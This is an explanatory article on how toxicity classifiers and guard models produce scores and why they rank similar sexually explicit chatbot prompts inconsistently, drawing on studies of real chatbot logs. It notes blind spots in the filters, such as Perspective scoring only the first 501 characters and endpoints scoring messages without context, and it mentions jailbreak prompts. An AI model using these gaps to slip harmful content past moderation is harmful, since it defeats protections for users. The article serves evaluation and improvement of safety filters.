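# Why toxicity classifiers score similar sexually explicit prompts differently

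## What a toxicity score is and how classifiers produce it

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a text and returns one or more scores between 0 and 1, each an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful or offensive in some way. News sites and forums use these scores to sort reader comments. AI developers use them to filter training data and to check chatbot prompts and replies. The same classifier can give very different scores to two prompts with similar sexual vocabulary, and the most harmful request sometimes gets the lowest score. This happens partly because of how the classifier calculates its scores and what its developers trained it to estimate.

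### From text to number

A toxicity classifier first splits a comment into pieces. Most language models use tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Perspective API, the classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit offers to websites and researchers, uses bytes, which are smaller. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in the raw bytes of the text, considers blocks of one to four bytes at every position, and learns how much weight to give each block. Lees and colleagues chose bytes because a fixed vocabulary works poorly for misspellings, emojis and deliberate disguises such as a digit in place of a letter.

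The model converts each piece into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Its layers then adjust each vector based on the others, so "silly" is represented differently in this comment than in "silly putty". This produces a representation of the whole text, which a final set of learned weights turns into one raw value, z, for each category of content that the classifier scores separately, such as toxicity, threat or sexual content.

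The raw value can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the comment gets z = −1 for toxicity, then p = 1 / (1 + 2.72), or about 0.27. If replacing "silly" with "stupid" raises z to 1, the score rises to about 0.73. These z values are invented to illustrate the real shape of the curve. Raising z by two units increased the score by 0.46 in this example, but the same rise from z = 3 to z = 5 would only increase it from 0.95 to 0.99. A modest difference in z can therefore give two similar texts very different scores near the middle of the curve, but it barely changes the scores near either end.

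Each category also has its own z, so a text can score high for sexual content and low for toxicity. A comparison between two prompts therefore only makes sense within one category.

### What the number estimates

A classifier learns its weights from examples that people have labelled. In one of Jigsaw's public datasets, 3 to 10 people rated most comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on that data might predict a 70% likelihood that a reader will find it toxic. The production model that Lees and colleagues describe was trained on 38 million mostly English records that people had labelled for toxicity.

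Training works by penalizing the model for the gap between its score and the label. Lees and colleagues use a standard penalty called cross-entropy. For a comment that a share y of raters called toxic, it is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With y = 0.7, the penalty is smallest at p = 0.7, where its derivative, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. Over millions of examples, training pushes scores toward the share of raters who would apply the label.

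That formula doesn't measure how serious the content is. If ten out of ten raters call "You're an idiot" toxic, but only two out of ten say the same of a polite request for a stranger's home address and daily routine, a well-trained classifier should score the insult near 1 and the request near 0.2. The request could lead to far worse harm, so the scores would be wrong as a ranking of harm, but they are correct as estimates of what the raters would say.

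Confidence is distinct from both probability and severity. A score of 0.5 can arise because the training data held many similar comments and raters split evenly on them, or because the text resembles nothing in the training data. Developers often describe the score itself as the model's "confidence" in their documentation, which adds to the confusion.

Annotators can disagree widely about what is toxic, so it also matters whose judgement the score estimates. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five trained annotators Perspective's one-sentence definition of toxicity and the same 1,000 tweets sent to British politicians. One annotator marked 12 tweets as toxic and another marked 103. The study didn't test sexual prompts, but annotators using the same definition would probably disagree at least as much about them.

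### Thresholds and calibration

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as toxic or unsafe. Thresholds for Perspective usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024). The "stupid" comment above, which scored 0.73, counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. A harmless text that reaches the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful text that stays below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one.

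Researchers usually summarize the two kinds of error with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags). The F1 score, common in this literature, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective's calibration by sampling tweets evenly across the whole range of scores and treating the majority vote of their annotators as the correct label. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. Perspective was much better at ranking tweets than at estimating these probabilities. Given one toxic and one non-toxic tweet at random, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues then used the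 annotators' labels to recalibrate the scores, which reduced the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets held back from the recalibration.

This model predates the 2022 one, so its exact figures are out of date, but the distinction between order and scale still matters. Vidgen and colleagues point out that a score twice as high does not mean a text is twice as likely to be abusive or that the abuse is twice as strong.

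Perspective's scores can differ from the actual probability that a text is toxic, partly because of how Jigsaw normalizes them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, that the company normalizes the scores to a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore means, at best, a 70% chance that a text is toxic if it comes from a collection in which half the texts are toxic. Most real collections have a very different proportion of toxic text.

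Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. If s is the score and π is the share of toxic texts in the collection at hand, the corrected probability is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

provided that the toxic texts in the collection resemble those in the balanced set, and likewise the non-toxic ones. Where one text in ten is toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.21, and a score of 0.9 to exactly 0.5. Where one in a hundred is toxic, even 0.9 corresponds to only about 0.08. The first of these results is close to what Vidgen and colleagues measured, though the match may be partly luck. Their annotators were not Jigsaw's raters, and political tweets are not typical comments.

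The model is trained on the share of raters who apply a label, but after normalization the published score no longer equals that share. This can mislead a researcher about how many prompts in a set are toxic. Normalization preserves the order of the texts because it adjusts all scores along one curve, so it cannot explain why one sexual prompt scores higher than another.

### Perspective API and Detoxify

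Perspective has been the standard tool for scoring toxicity for a decade, although Jigsaw is closing it on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It returns a toxicity score and, on request, separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, as listed on Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Researchers tend to keep only the toxicity score.

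The service scores each text without the conversation around it. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. The harmful part of a role-play request may therefore have no effect on the score if it comes in the third paragraph.

Unitary's Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. It also outputs a set of numbers between 0 and 1, but it covers seven languages compared with Perspective's eighteen. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, whereas Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without giving users a way to stay on a particular version.

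### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier through its moderation endpoint, an online service that accepts text and images. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model, built by replacing the last layer of a small GPT model with eight separate output heads, one per category. Five heads covered broad categories such as sexual content and violence, and the other three covered severe subcategories, including sexual content involving minors. Because the severe subcategories are scored separately, a higher sexual-content score means that the content is more likely to be sexual, not that it is more severe.

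The current version dates from September 2024. It returns an overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, and a score for each category, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI's older documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says the new model's scores are calibrated to represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy. A score of 0.7 from the new model therefore means something different from a 0.7 under the older documentation. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to expect further upgrades, after which they may need to recalibrate any thresholds they have set.

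In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the endpoint gave a single frame from a war film a score of 0.86 for violence, which it flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it did not. In another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reports an image that the endpoint flagged for violence at 0.35, a lower score than the unflagged 0.38. Unless OpenAI changed the cutoffs between those two cases, they differ by category, and the guide does not list them.

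OpenAI reports its classifier's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every text that belongs to a category scores above every text that does not. On a public test set, run at the model's release, the current model reached 0.950 for sexual content, the highest of its thirteen categories. It reached 0.872 for sexual content involving minors and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The result for sexual content measures how well the classifier tells sexual from non-sexual text. It doesn't measure whether two similar sexual prompts get similar scores, or whether the worse of the two scores higher.

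### Guard models

Newer systems replace the specialized classifier with a guard model, a language model trained to classify whether a prompt or response breaks a written safety policy. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The software typically combines the policy and the conversation into one prompt, and the guard model completes it with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

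A verdict is a word, but it is possible to get a score from it. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a raw value, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take just the two logits that matter and compute

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

Dividing top and bottom by e^(z_unsafe) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))). This is the logistic function again, with the difference between the two logits in place of z. If the logit for "unsafe" is 2.4 and the logit for "safe" is 2.0, the difference is 0.4 and the score is about 0.60. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same formula in an open-source moderation platform and suggests thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Text that scores 0.60 would count as unsafe at the first two thresholds and safe at the third. Some guard models answer "Yes" or "No" to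 a question about the policy, and their scores are calculated the same way from the logits for those words.

The result looks like a Perspective score, but it comes from different training. Perspective's model learned from the share of raters who applied a label to each text. A guard model usually learns from a single verdict per text, so its score reflects the probability it assigns to one word relative to another. A score of 0.60 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of people would apply the label.

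Qwen3Guard's training labels came mostly from language models rather than people. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, many of them labeled by a vote among several of the developer's own language models, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The mix of examples also affected the verdicts. In preliminary experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples led the model to move some borderline texts from unsafe to safe, even though the texts and the policy had not changed.

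Qwen3Guard returns one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe) instead of the usual number, and its user decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li, whose platform competes with Qwen3Guard, argue that a continuous threshold is impossible because the model writes a structured line of text whose first token doesn't contain the verdict. Their claim seems too strong, because the model's weights are public and a user could read the logits at the later position where the verdict appears.

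The better mode depends on the test. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another set, it has 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two sets evidently differed on what counts as harmful. The same report shows that newer versions of other guard models do not always do better. Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9 on English prompts, while Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4. All these tests mix sexual prompts with many other kinds.

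A guard model's score might still track severity, even though nobody trained it to. Ding and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting prompts into five tiers, from benign to extreme, across seven kinds of risk including sexual content. They then drew the line between safe and unsafe at three different points on that scale and tuned a separate threshold for each. If scores rose steadily with severity, a higher threshold should work well for a more lenient policy. It did not for existing guard models, and Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between its best setting and its worst.

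Some of that fall occurs because F1 tends to drop when there are fewer unsafe prompts to find. Half of the prompts count as unsafe under the strictest policy and only a quarter under the most lenient. But FlexGuard, a model that Ding and colleagues trained on severity ratings from 0 to 100, had results that held up much better on the same prompts as the policy changed. A classifier can learn to score severity, at least roughly, if its developers label the training data by severity.

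## Inconsistent scores on sexual prompts in chatbot logs

OpenAI's endpoint separates sexual from non-sexual text well on average, but it can make large errors on individual prompts. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) reports three sexual prompts from real chatbot conversations that the endpoint scored at 0.36, 0.01 and 0, though the last was by far the most harmful.

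### Three prompts from one dataset

The prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations between users and 25 language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered it between April and August 2023 through a free website that required no registration. They kept unsafe conversations so that other researchers could study them, and they attached the output of OpenAI's moderation endpoint to every message. The endpoint flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. Of those conversations, 33,968 (62%) had a flag for sexual content, compared with 21,167 for harassment and 9,499 for violence. Some had flags in several categories.

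Schneider and colleagues wanted to know whether users or models start toxic exchanges. They removed conversations that looked script-generated from the 777,000 English ones, which left 295,000. They then randomly sampled 500 conversations in which at least one turn (a single message from the user or the model) scored 0.25 or higher. In each one, they found the highest-scoring turn and read everything that led up to it. Users had usually asked for the toxic content or provoked it.

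The three researchers disagreed with the classifier in 8% of these conversations, or about 40 of the 500. In 4.6% they thought the classifier was wrong. One example was a programmer's question about how to remove "children", which in web programming are elements nested inside another element. In the other 3.4% they thought the answer depended on context, as with a harsh claim about a country's human rights record that might be true.

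The sexual prompts appear among the examples of misclassification:

- A question about an adult film performer scored 0.36.
- A request for a graphic sexual story involving a minor scored 0.
- A short, explicit follow-up to an earlier message scored 0.01.

Schneider and colleagues call these scores inconsistent because the film question and the story request both contain a few sexual terms. Only the film question was wrongly scored as toxic, though they list all three turns under that error. The classifier made the opposite mistake with the story request and the follow-up, scoring harmful or explicit text as harmless.

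### Possible reasons for the gap

The film question asks for a fact, while the story request gives instructions for a piece of writing. The follow-up is only a few words long and makes little sense without the earlier turns. The classifier never saw those turns because, as *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) notes, the endpoint scored each message in isolation. Length, wording, purpose and missing context could each have affected the scores, and we can't tell which did from these three prompts because they differ in all of these ways.

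The case is still good evidence of a ranking error, because a question about a film performer scored higher than a request for sexual content involving a minor, which is more harmful. The ranking is also wrong if the score measures only how sexual a text is, since a request for a graphic sexual story is more plainly sexual than a question about a performer.

The gap is also large on the classifier's own scale. Inverting the logistic function turns each score back into its raw value z:

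z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.36 corresponds to z = −0.58, and 0.01 to z = −4.6. The logistic function never returns exactly 0, so the reported 0 is presumably rounded from a value below 0.005, which puts z below −5.3. If OpenAI publishes the logistic output without further adjustment, the z values for the film question and the story request differ by at least 4.7, which means the classifier gave the film question more than 100 times the odds of belonging to the category. The story request and the follow-up could have almost the same z, so the difference between 0 and 0.01 means little.

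#### A separate category for minors

One possible explanation for the 0 is that the classifier gave its high score to a different category. In 2023, OpenAI's endpoint already had a separate category for sexual content involving minors. Zeng and colleagues count eleven scores per message in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer's output from the same generation of the model, posted in the forum thread *Something wrong in text moderation API*, also has eleven scores, including 0.017 for sexual content and 0.002 for sexual content involving minors.

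Schneider and colleagues don't say which category their three scores belong to. They mention eight categories and focus on harassment, violence and sexual content. If the story request's 0 is its general sexual score, the request could still have scored high in the category for sexual content involving minors, and the endpoint might have flagged it.

This would make the error less serious but wouldn't remove it. OpenAI currently defines the narrower category as sexual content that includes someone under 18, so anything that belongs there also counts as sexual content. The story request should have scored high in both, but nothing in the calculation forces the two scores to agree. Anyone with access to the dataset could settle the question by looking up the message, because the release includes all eleven scores.

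#### The version of the classifier

Zheng and colleagues don't say which version of OpenAI's model produced the released scores, but they mention two, 005 and 006. OpenAI introduced 006 on 25 August 2023, at the very end of the collection period, and Zheng and colleagues built a test from messages in the dataset that 005 had failed to flag. The released scores probably come from 005, judging by the dates and the design of the test.

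The newer version, 006, also missed sexual requests. Zheng and colleagues list a request for help with an erotic story and one for a story involving sexual violence among the messages it failed to flag. The first could be harmless fiction between adults, but both fit their description of the sexual category.

The researchers also measured how well several models sorted messages into five categories, using a test set built around 110 toxic messages that version 005 had missed. Version 006 had an F1 score of 0.36, while GPT-4, which received a written description of the categories, had 0.71. The test is unusually hard for OpenAI's classifier because it consists largely of messages that 005 missed, and 006 probably misses many of the same ones, so the results don't give an overall error rate for either version. OpenAI has since replaced both, and its *text-moderation* page now lists the text-only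 model as a previous generation.

#### How the conversations entered the sample

The sample included only conversations with a turn that scored at least 0.25, so the 8% figure doesn't measure the classifier's error rate. The story request and the follow-up were presumably included because another message in their conversations scored high enough. A conversation could not be selected if all its messages, including the model's replies, scored below 0.25, however harmful its prompts were.

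The figure is therefore closer to a rate of false alarms among high-scoring conversations. The classifier did fairly well on that measure, since the researchers agreed with it 92% of the time. Estimating how many harmful prompts score low requires reading low-scoring prompts too, or comparing the classifier with a second one.

### Disagreement between Detoxify and OpenAI in WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) made the second kind of comparison in *WildChat*. They gave free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and collected about a million between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. They then ran Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint on the user and chatbot turns.

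Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% had flags from both. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| Share of user turns | OpenAI flag | No OpenAI flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flag | 3.73% | 4.39% | 8.12% |
| No Detoxify flag | 2.32% | 89.56% | 91.88% |
| Total | 6.05% | 93.95% | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues report that at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns (the table gives 10.44% because of rounding). Both classifiers flagged 3.73% of turns, so they agreed on only about 36% of the turns that either one flagged.

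The data covers all kinds of toxicity, but most of it is sexual. According to Zhao and colleagues, sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's endpoint flagged. Their appendix gives a sexual rate of 5.93%. If that rate refers to the same turns, it would be 98% of the flagged user turns, which doesn't match the 88.51%. Detoxify's most common category in WildChat was also sexually explicit text, at 4.81%.

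#### Agreement beyond chance

The overlap excludes turns that neither classifier flagged. If those count as agreement, the two classifiers agreed on about 93% of user turns (3.73% flagged by both and 89.56% flagged by neither). That figure is high partly because most chatbot prompts are harmless, and two classifiers that rarely flag anything will agree on most of them by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would occur if each classifier kept its own rate of flagging but chose turns at random:

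κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

By chance, both would flag a turn with probability 0.0812 × 0.0605, or 0.005, and neither would flag it with probability 0.9188 × 0.9395, or 0.863. Together these make p_e about 0.868. So

κ = (0.933 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two classifiers have a kappa of about 0.5. For chatbot turns, it is about 0.53.

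Some of the shortfall comes from thresholds. Zhao and colleagues counted a turn as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a low cutoff they chose after initial experiments, and they used OpenAI's own flags for the endpoint. Detoxify flagged more turns overall, so kappa could not have reached 1. If Detoxify's total had stayed the same but included every turn that OpenAI flagged, kappa would have been about 0.84. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which turns to flag rather than how many.

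Repeated prompts don't explain much of the disagreement either. WildChat contains many copies of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, and several popular ones ask for sexual writing. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreaks. Roughly 177,000 user turns were flagged by only one classifier, so these jailbreaks would make up less than 6% of the disagreements even if the classifiers had disagreed on every copy.

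#### Who was right when they disagreed

Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. They don't report how many they checked or the exact share that were toxic. Still, the check suggests the classifiers disagreed mainly because each missed toxic turns that the other caught.

If every flag was correct, OpenAI's endpoint caught at most 6.05 / 10.46, or 58%, of the toxic user turns, and Detoxify caught at most 78%. Each figure would be lower if both classifiers missed some toxic turns, and higher if some of the other classifier's flags were wrong. The story request with a score of 0 would be one of the missed turns, unless the category for minors flagged it.

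The published totals aren't detailed enough to make the same table for sexual turns alone. Kappa also measures agreement only on yes-or-no flags, so two classifiers could flag exactly the same sexual prompts and both still give the worst one the lowest score.

### Five chatbots in ShareChat

WildChat's users all talked to OpenAI's models. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five services from links that users had shared publicly. They scored the turns with the same two classifiers, again with Detoxify's threshold at 0.1. Judging by the date, OpenAI's endpoint was probably running its current model by then. The table shows the percentage of turns each classifier flagged.

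| Platform | User turns, Detoxify | User turns, OpenAI | Chatbot turns, Detoxify | Chatbot turns, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The choice of classifier changes which service appears to have the most toxic users. Detoxify ranks Claude first, at 5.6%, while OpenAI's endpoint ranks Grok first and Claude fourth. The Claude figures are based on only 946 conversations, so this reversal could be due to chance, but the classifiers also differ on the larger platforms. On Perplexity, Detoxify flagged more than twice as many user turns as OpenAI's endpoint did.

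Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's classifier on all five services, while OpenAI's classifier flagged more chatbot turns on every service except Claude. In WildChat, too, Detoxify flagged more user turns and OpenAI's classifier flagged more chatbot turns. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for how users and assistants write. If they are right, a sexual request and the story a chatbot writes in response could get different scores because of style as well as content.

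Yan and colleagues don't report how many ShareChat turns both classifiers flagged, so readers can't calculate the overlap or kappa. On Gemini, for example, the classifiers flagged similar shares of user turns (4.3% and 3.8%), but they could have flagged largely different turns. The table also covers all kinds of toxicity, not just sexual content, and ShareChat probably underrepresents sexual conversations because people choose which ones to share.

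### Missed prompts in ToxicChat

Neither WildChat nor ShareChat has human labels for a representative set of turns. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides labels for 10,166 prompts that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Some of LMSYS-Chat-1M also came from Vicuna's public demo, so the ToxicChat users were probably similar to those in Schneider and colleagues' sample.

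Four researchers labelled the prompts. In a trial on 720 prompts they agreed 96% of the time, and they considered about 7% of the full set toxic. Lin and colleagues then tested several classifiers on the human-labelled prompts in the test half, using OpenAI's own flags and a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 |
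| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective were usually right when they flagged a prompt, but OpenAI's endpoint missed 88% of the toxic prompts and Perspective missed 97%. HateBERT, a model built to detect abusive language, caught most toxic prompts but raised about fifteen false alarms for every correct flag.

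Perspective's recall would probably have been even lower without a shortcut in the labelling. To save work, Lin and colleagues assumed that prompts in the first batch were non-toxic if Perspective scored them below about 0.04, and left them out of the evaluation. Any toxic prompts among them therefore didn't lower Perspective's recall. The effect should be small, because the trial suggested that the filter would miss only about one toxic prompt in 48.

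High precision and low recall fit the findings of Schneider and colleagues, who started from high scores and mostly agreed with the classifier. Lin and colleagues also read prompts with low scores and found many toxic ones. This suggests that errors like the scores of 0 for the story request and 0.01 for the follow-up are more common than errors like the 0.36 for the film question. But ToxicChat mixes sexual prompts with insults, hate and jailbreaks, so it doesn't establish how much more common they are for sexual prompts.

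The scores were still of some use despite the low recall. In their trial, Lin and colleagues found that higher scores generally went with a higher likelihood of toxicity, but no threshold separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well. This matches what Vidgen and colleagues found with tweets.

The last row of the table suggests that training data is one reason for the errors. RoBERTa, a small general-purpose language model, caught 69% of the toxic prompts after training on half of ToxicChat. Lin and colleagues also trained it on six older datasets, most of them from outside chatbot conversations, and every version had a lower F1. People on social media tend to state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A classifier trained on social media posts can miss a harmful request because the request contains no abuse.

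The best current classifiers perform much better than those tested in 2023. In its loose mode, Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat, four times what OpenAI's endpoint scored when Lin and colleagues tested it. But many researchers still use the old scores.

### Later work on the same logs

Zeng and colleagues published an audit of LMSYS-Chat-1M in September 2026 that uses the moderation scores from 2023. It covers almost 1.5 million English user turns. The moderation endpoint flagged 3.65% of them, and it flagged 2.58% as sexual, which is about 70% of all flagged turns.

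Zeng and colleagues compared these flags with a lexicon of search patterns for hostile or coercive messages to the chatbot, including attempts to pressure it into sexual content. The lexicon flagged 31,755 turns, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 12,258 of those. These totals give a kappa of about 0.26, roughly half the value for Detoxify and OpenAI in WildChat. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.12, but only for the endpoint's harassment and hate flags. Low agreement is expected because the lexicon is designed to detect hostility toward the chatbot, while the endpoint is designed to detect harmful content about anyone. A polite request for a sexual story can trigger the endpoint without matching anything in the lexicon.

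In the audit, the endpoint flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to users who arrive with an adversarial or explicit prompt ready. Part of the drop could instead come from follow-ups that the endpoint couldn't interpret without the earlier messages, like the one that scored 0.01. Schneider and colleagues noticed that users sometimes continued a toxic exchange with an innocuous phrase such as "Tell me more". Separating the two explanations would require rescoring the later messages with the conversation included.

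Old scores also influence the training of new classifiers. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for specialized domains, includes 5,345 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,680 from WildChat. Its developers used labels from OpenAI's moderation endpoint to balance benign and harmful prompts in both sets. A harmful sexual request that the endpoint had scored near 0 would count as benign in such a sample unless later labelling corrected it.

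## How each classifier's definitions treat sexual content

Two classifiers can disagree about a sexual prompt without either making a mistake, because their developers define the categories differently. Perspective's toxicity score estimates whether readers would find a comment rude, while OpenAI's sexual score estimates whether a text is meant to arouse. A love scene between two adults could correctly get a low score from Perspective and a high one from OpenAI. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between classifiers in the chatbot logs.

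### The current definitions

Perspective API's website defines toxicity. The manual for the *perspective package*, a tool for using the service from the programming language R, repeats Jigsaw's definition of the sexually explicit attribute. The other definitions below come from OpenAI's moderation guide, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and Google's paper about its guard model, *ShieldGemma* (2024).

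| Classifier and category | What counts | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | A "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably "make someone leave a discussion" | None |
| Perspective, sexually explicit | References to sexual acts, body parts or other lewd content | None |
| OpenAI, sexual | Content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", for example by describing sexual activity, and content that promotes sexual services | Sex education and wellness |
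| OpenAI, sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | None |
| Llama Guard 4, sexual content | Depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts | None |
| ShieldGemma, sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or other lewd content, such as graphic descriptions or text "aimed at causing arousal" | Medical or scientific terms for anatomy, and sex education |

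A question about reproductive anatomy meets Perspective's definition of sexually explicit because it mentions a body part. It doesn't meet OpenAI's definition, because it isn't meant to arouse, and ShieldGemma's policy specifically permits it. Apart from that exception, ShieldGemma's wording is close to Perspective's, which also comes from Google, but it doesn't mention body parts.

None of the six definitions has an exception for art or literature. An erotic passage from a classic novel counts as sexual content under Llama Guard's policy, even if the user wants help with an essay about it. Under OpenAI's definition, the classification depends on whether the author meant to arouse the reader, which a rater has to guess. ShieldGemma's policy on violence makes allowances for historical and educational context, so Google could have written a similar exception for sexual content.

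*AEGIS* (2024), which describes versions of Llama Guard retrained on a different policy, has more detailed exceptions than any of these. Its policy lists things a chatbot should not do, such as hold erotic conversations or encourage people to engage in sexual activities, and things it can do, such as give general information about sexual activities or guidance on sexual health. The two lists can conflict. Advice for a couple who want to resume their sex life after an illness is guidance on sexual health, but it also encourages sexual activity.

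Meta has published two different policies for Llama Guard 4. The table uses the one Meta provides for the model's prompt. The model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, defines the sexual content category as "Responses that contain erotica". A description of a nude statue arguably depicts a nude adult but is hardly erotica, so it could violate the prompt version of the policy but not the model card version.

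The same text can also fall into different categories under different classifiers. A discreetly worded advertisement for an escort service meets OpenAI's definition of sexual content because it promotes sexual services. Llama Guard's model card lists prostitution under sex-related crimes. Perspective might give the advertisement a low score for sexually explicit content because it mentions no sexual act or body part.

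#### Requests for sexual content

A prompt often asks for sexual content without containing much of it. ShieldGemma's policy for user input covers both prompts that contain prohibited content and prompts that seek it, so a plain request for an erotic story breaks the policy. OpenAI's definition covers content meant to arouse, and a one-line request usually isn't meant to arouse. Meta's policy for Llama Guard 4 describes what AI models should not create, although developers can also use the classifier to check users' messages.

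Read literally, OpenAI's definition would exclude many requests for erotic stories. The endpoint probably flags many of them anyway, since sexual content accounted for most of the user turns it flagged in WildChat. But a definition that doesn't mention requests leaves annotators to decide how to label them, and a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will tend to give inconsistent scores.

### Polite requests and toxicity

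A polite request to a chatbot for a love scene between two married adults insults nobody, so it should score low under the definition of toxicity. It refers to sex, so it should score higher on Perspective's sexually explicit attribute, especially if the user describes the scene in detail. These predictions are based on the definitions rather than measured scores, and particular words can raise the toxicity score of a polite text.

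Suppose another user asks, just as politely, for a scene in which one adult coerces the other into sex. The tone and most of the sexual vocabulary could be the same, so both prompts could get similar scores for toxicity and for sexually explicit content. Neither definition mentions consent, age or legality, so combining the two scores wouldn't help a researcher separate lawful erotica from abuse.

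Llama Guard 4 comes closer, because it has separate categories for sex crimes and child exploitation. But its sex crimes category covers content that enables, encourages or excuses such crimes. A story that depicts coercion without doing any of these would count only as sexual content, like the married couple's love scene.

Perspective's definition also depends on there being a discussion that people might leave. That makes sense for comments on a news article, where an explicit message from a stranger could well drive readers away. A private request to a chatbot has no such audience, so it is unclear what a high toxicity score would mean for that request.

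#### What Jigsaw's annotators labelled as toxic

Perspective's training labels don't quite match its public definition of toxicity. Under that definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's annotation scheme required only one of these two conditions.

The difference between the public definition and the annotation scheme could matter a lot for sexual text, which can make readers uncomfortable without being rude. Suppose ten annotators read a courteous but explicit message. One finds it rude and thinks it would drive people away, four find it polite but think it would drive people away, and five see no problem. One annotator would call the message toxic under the public definition, but five would under the annotation scheme. A model trained on the scheme's labels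 would learn to predict about 0.5 for such messages instead of 0.1.

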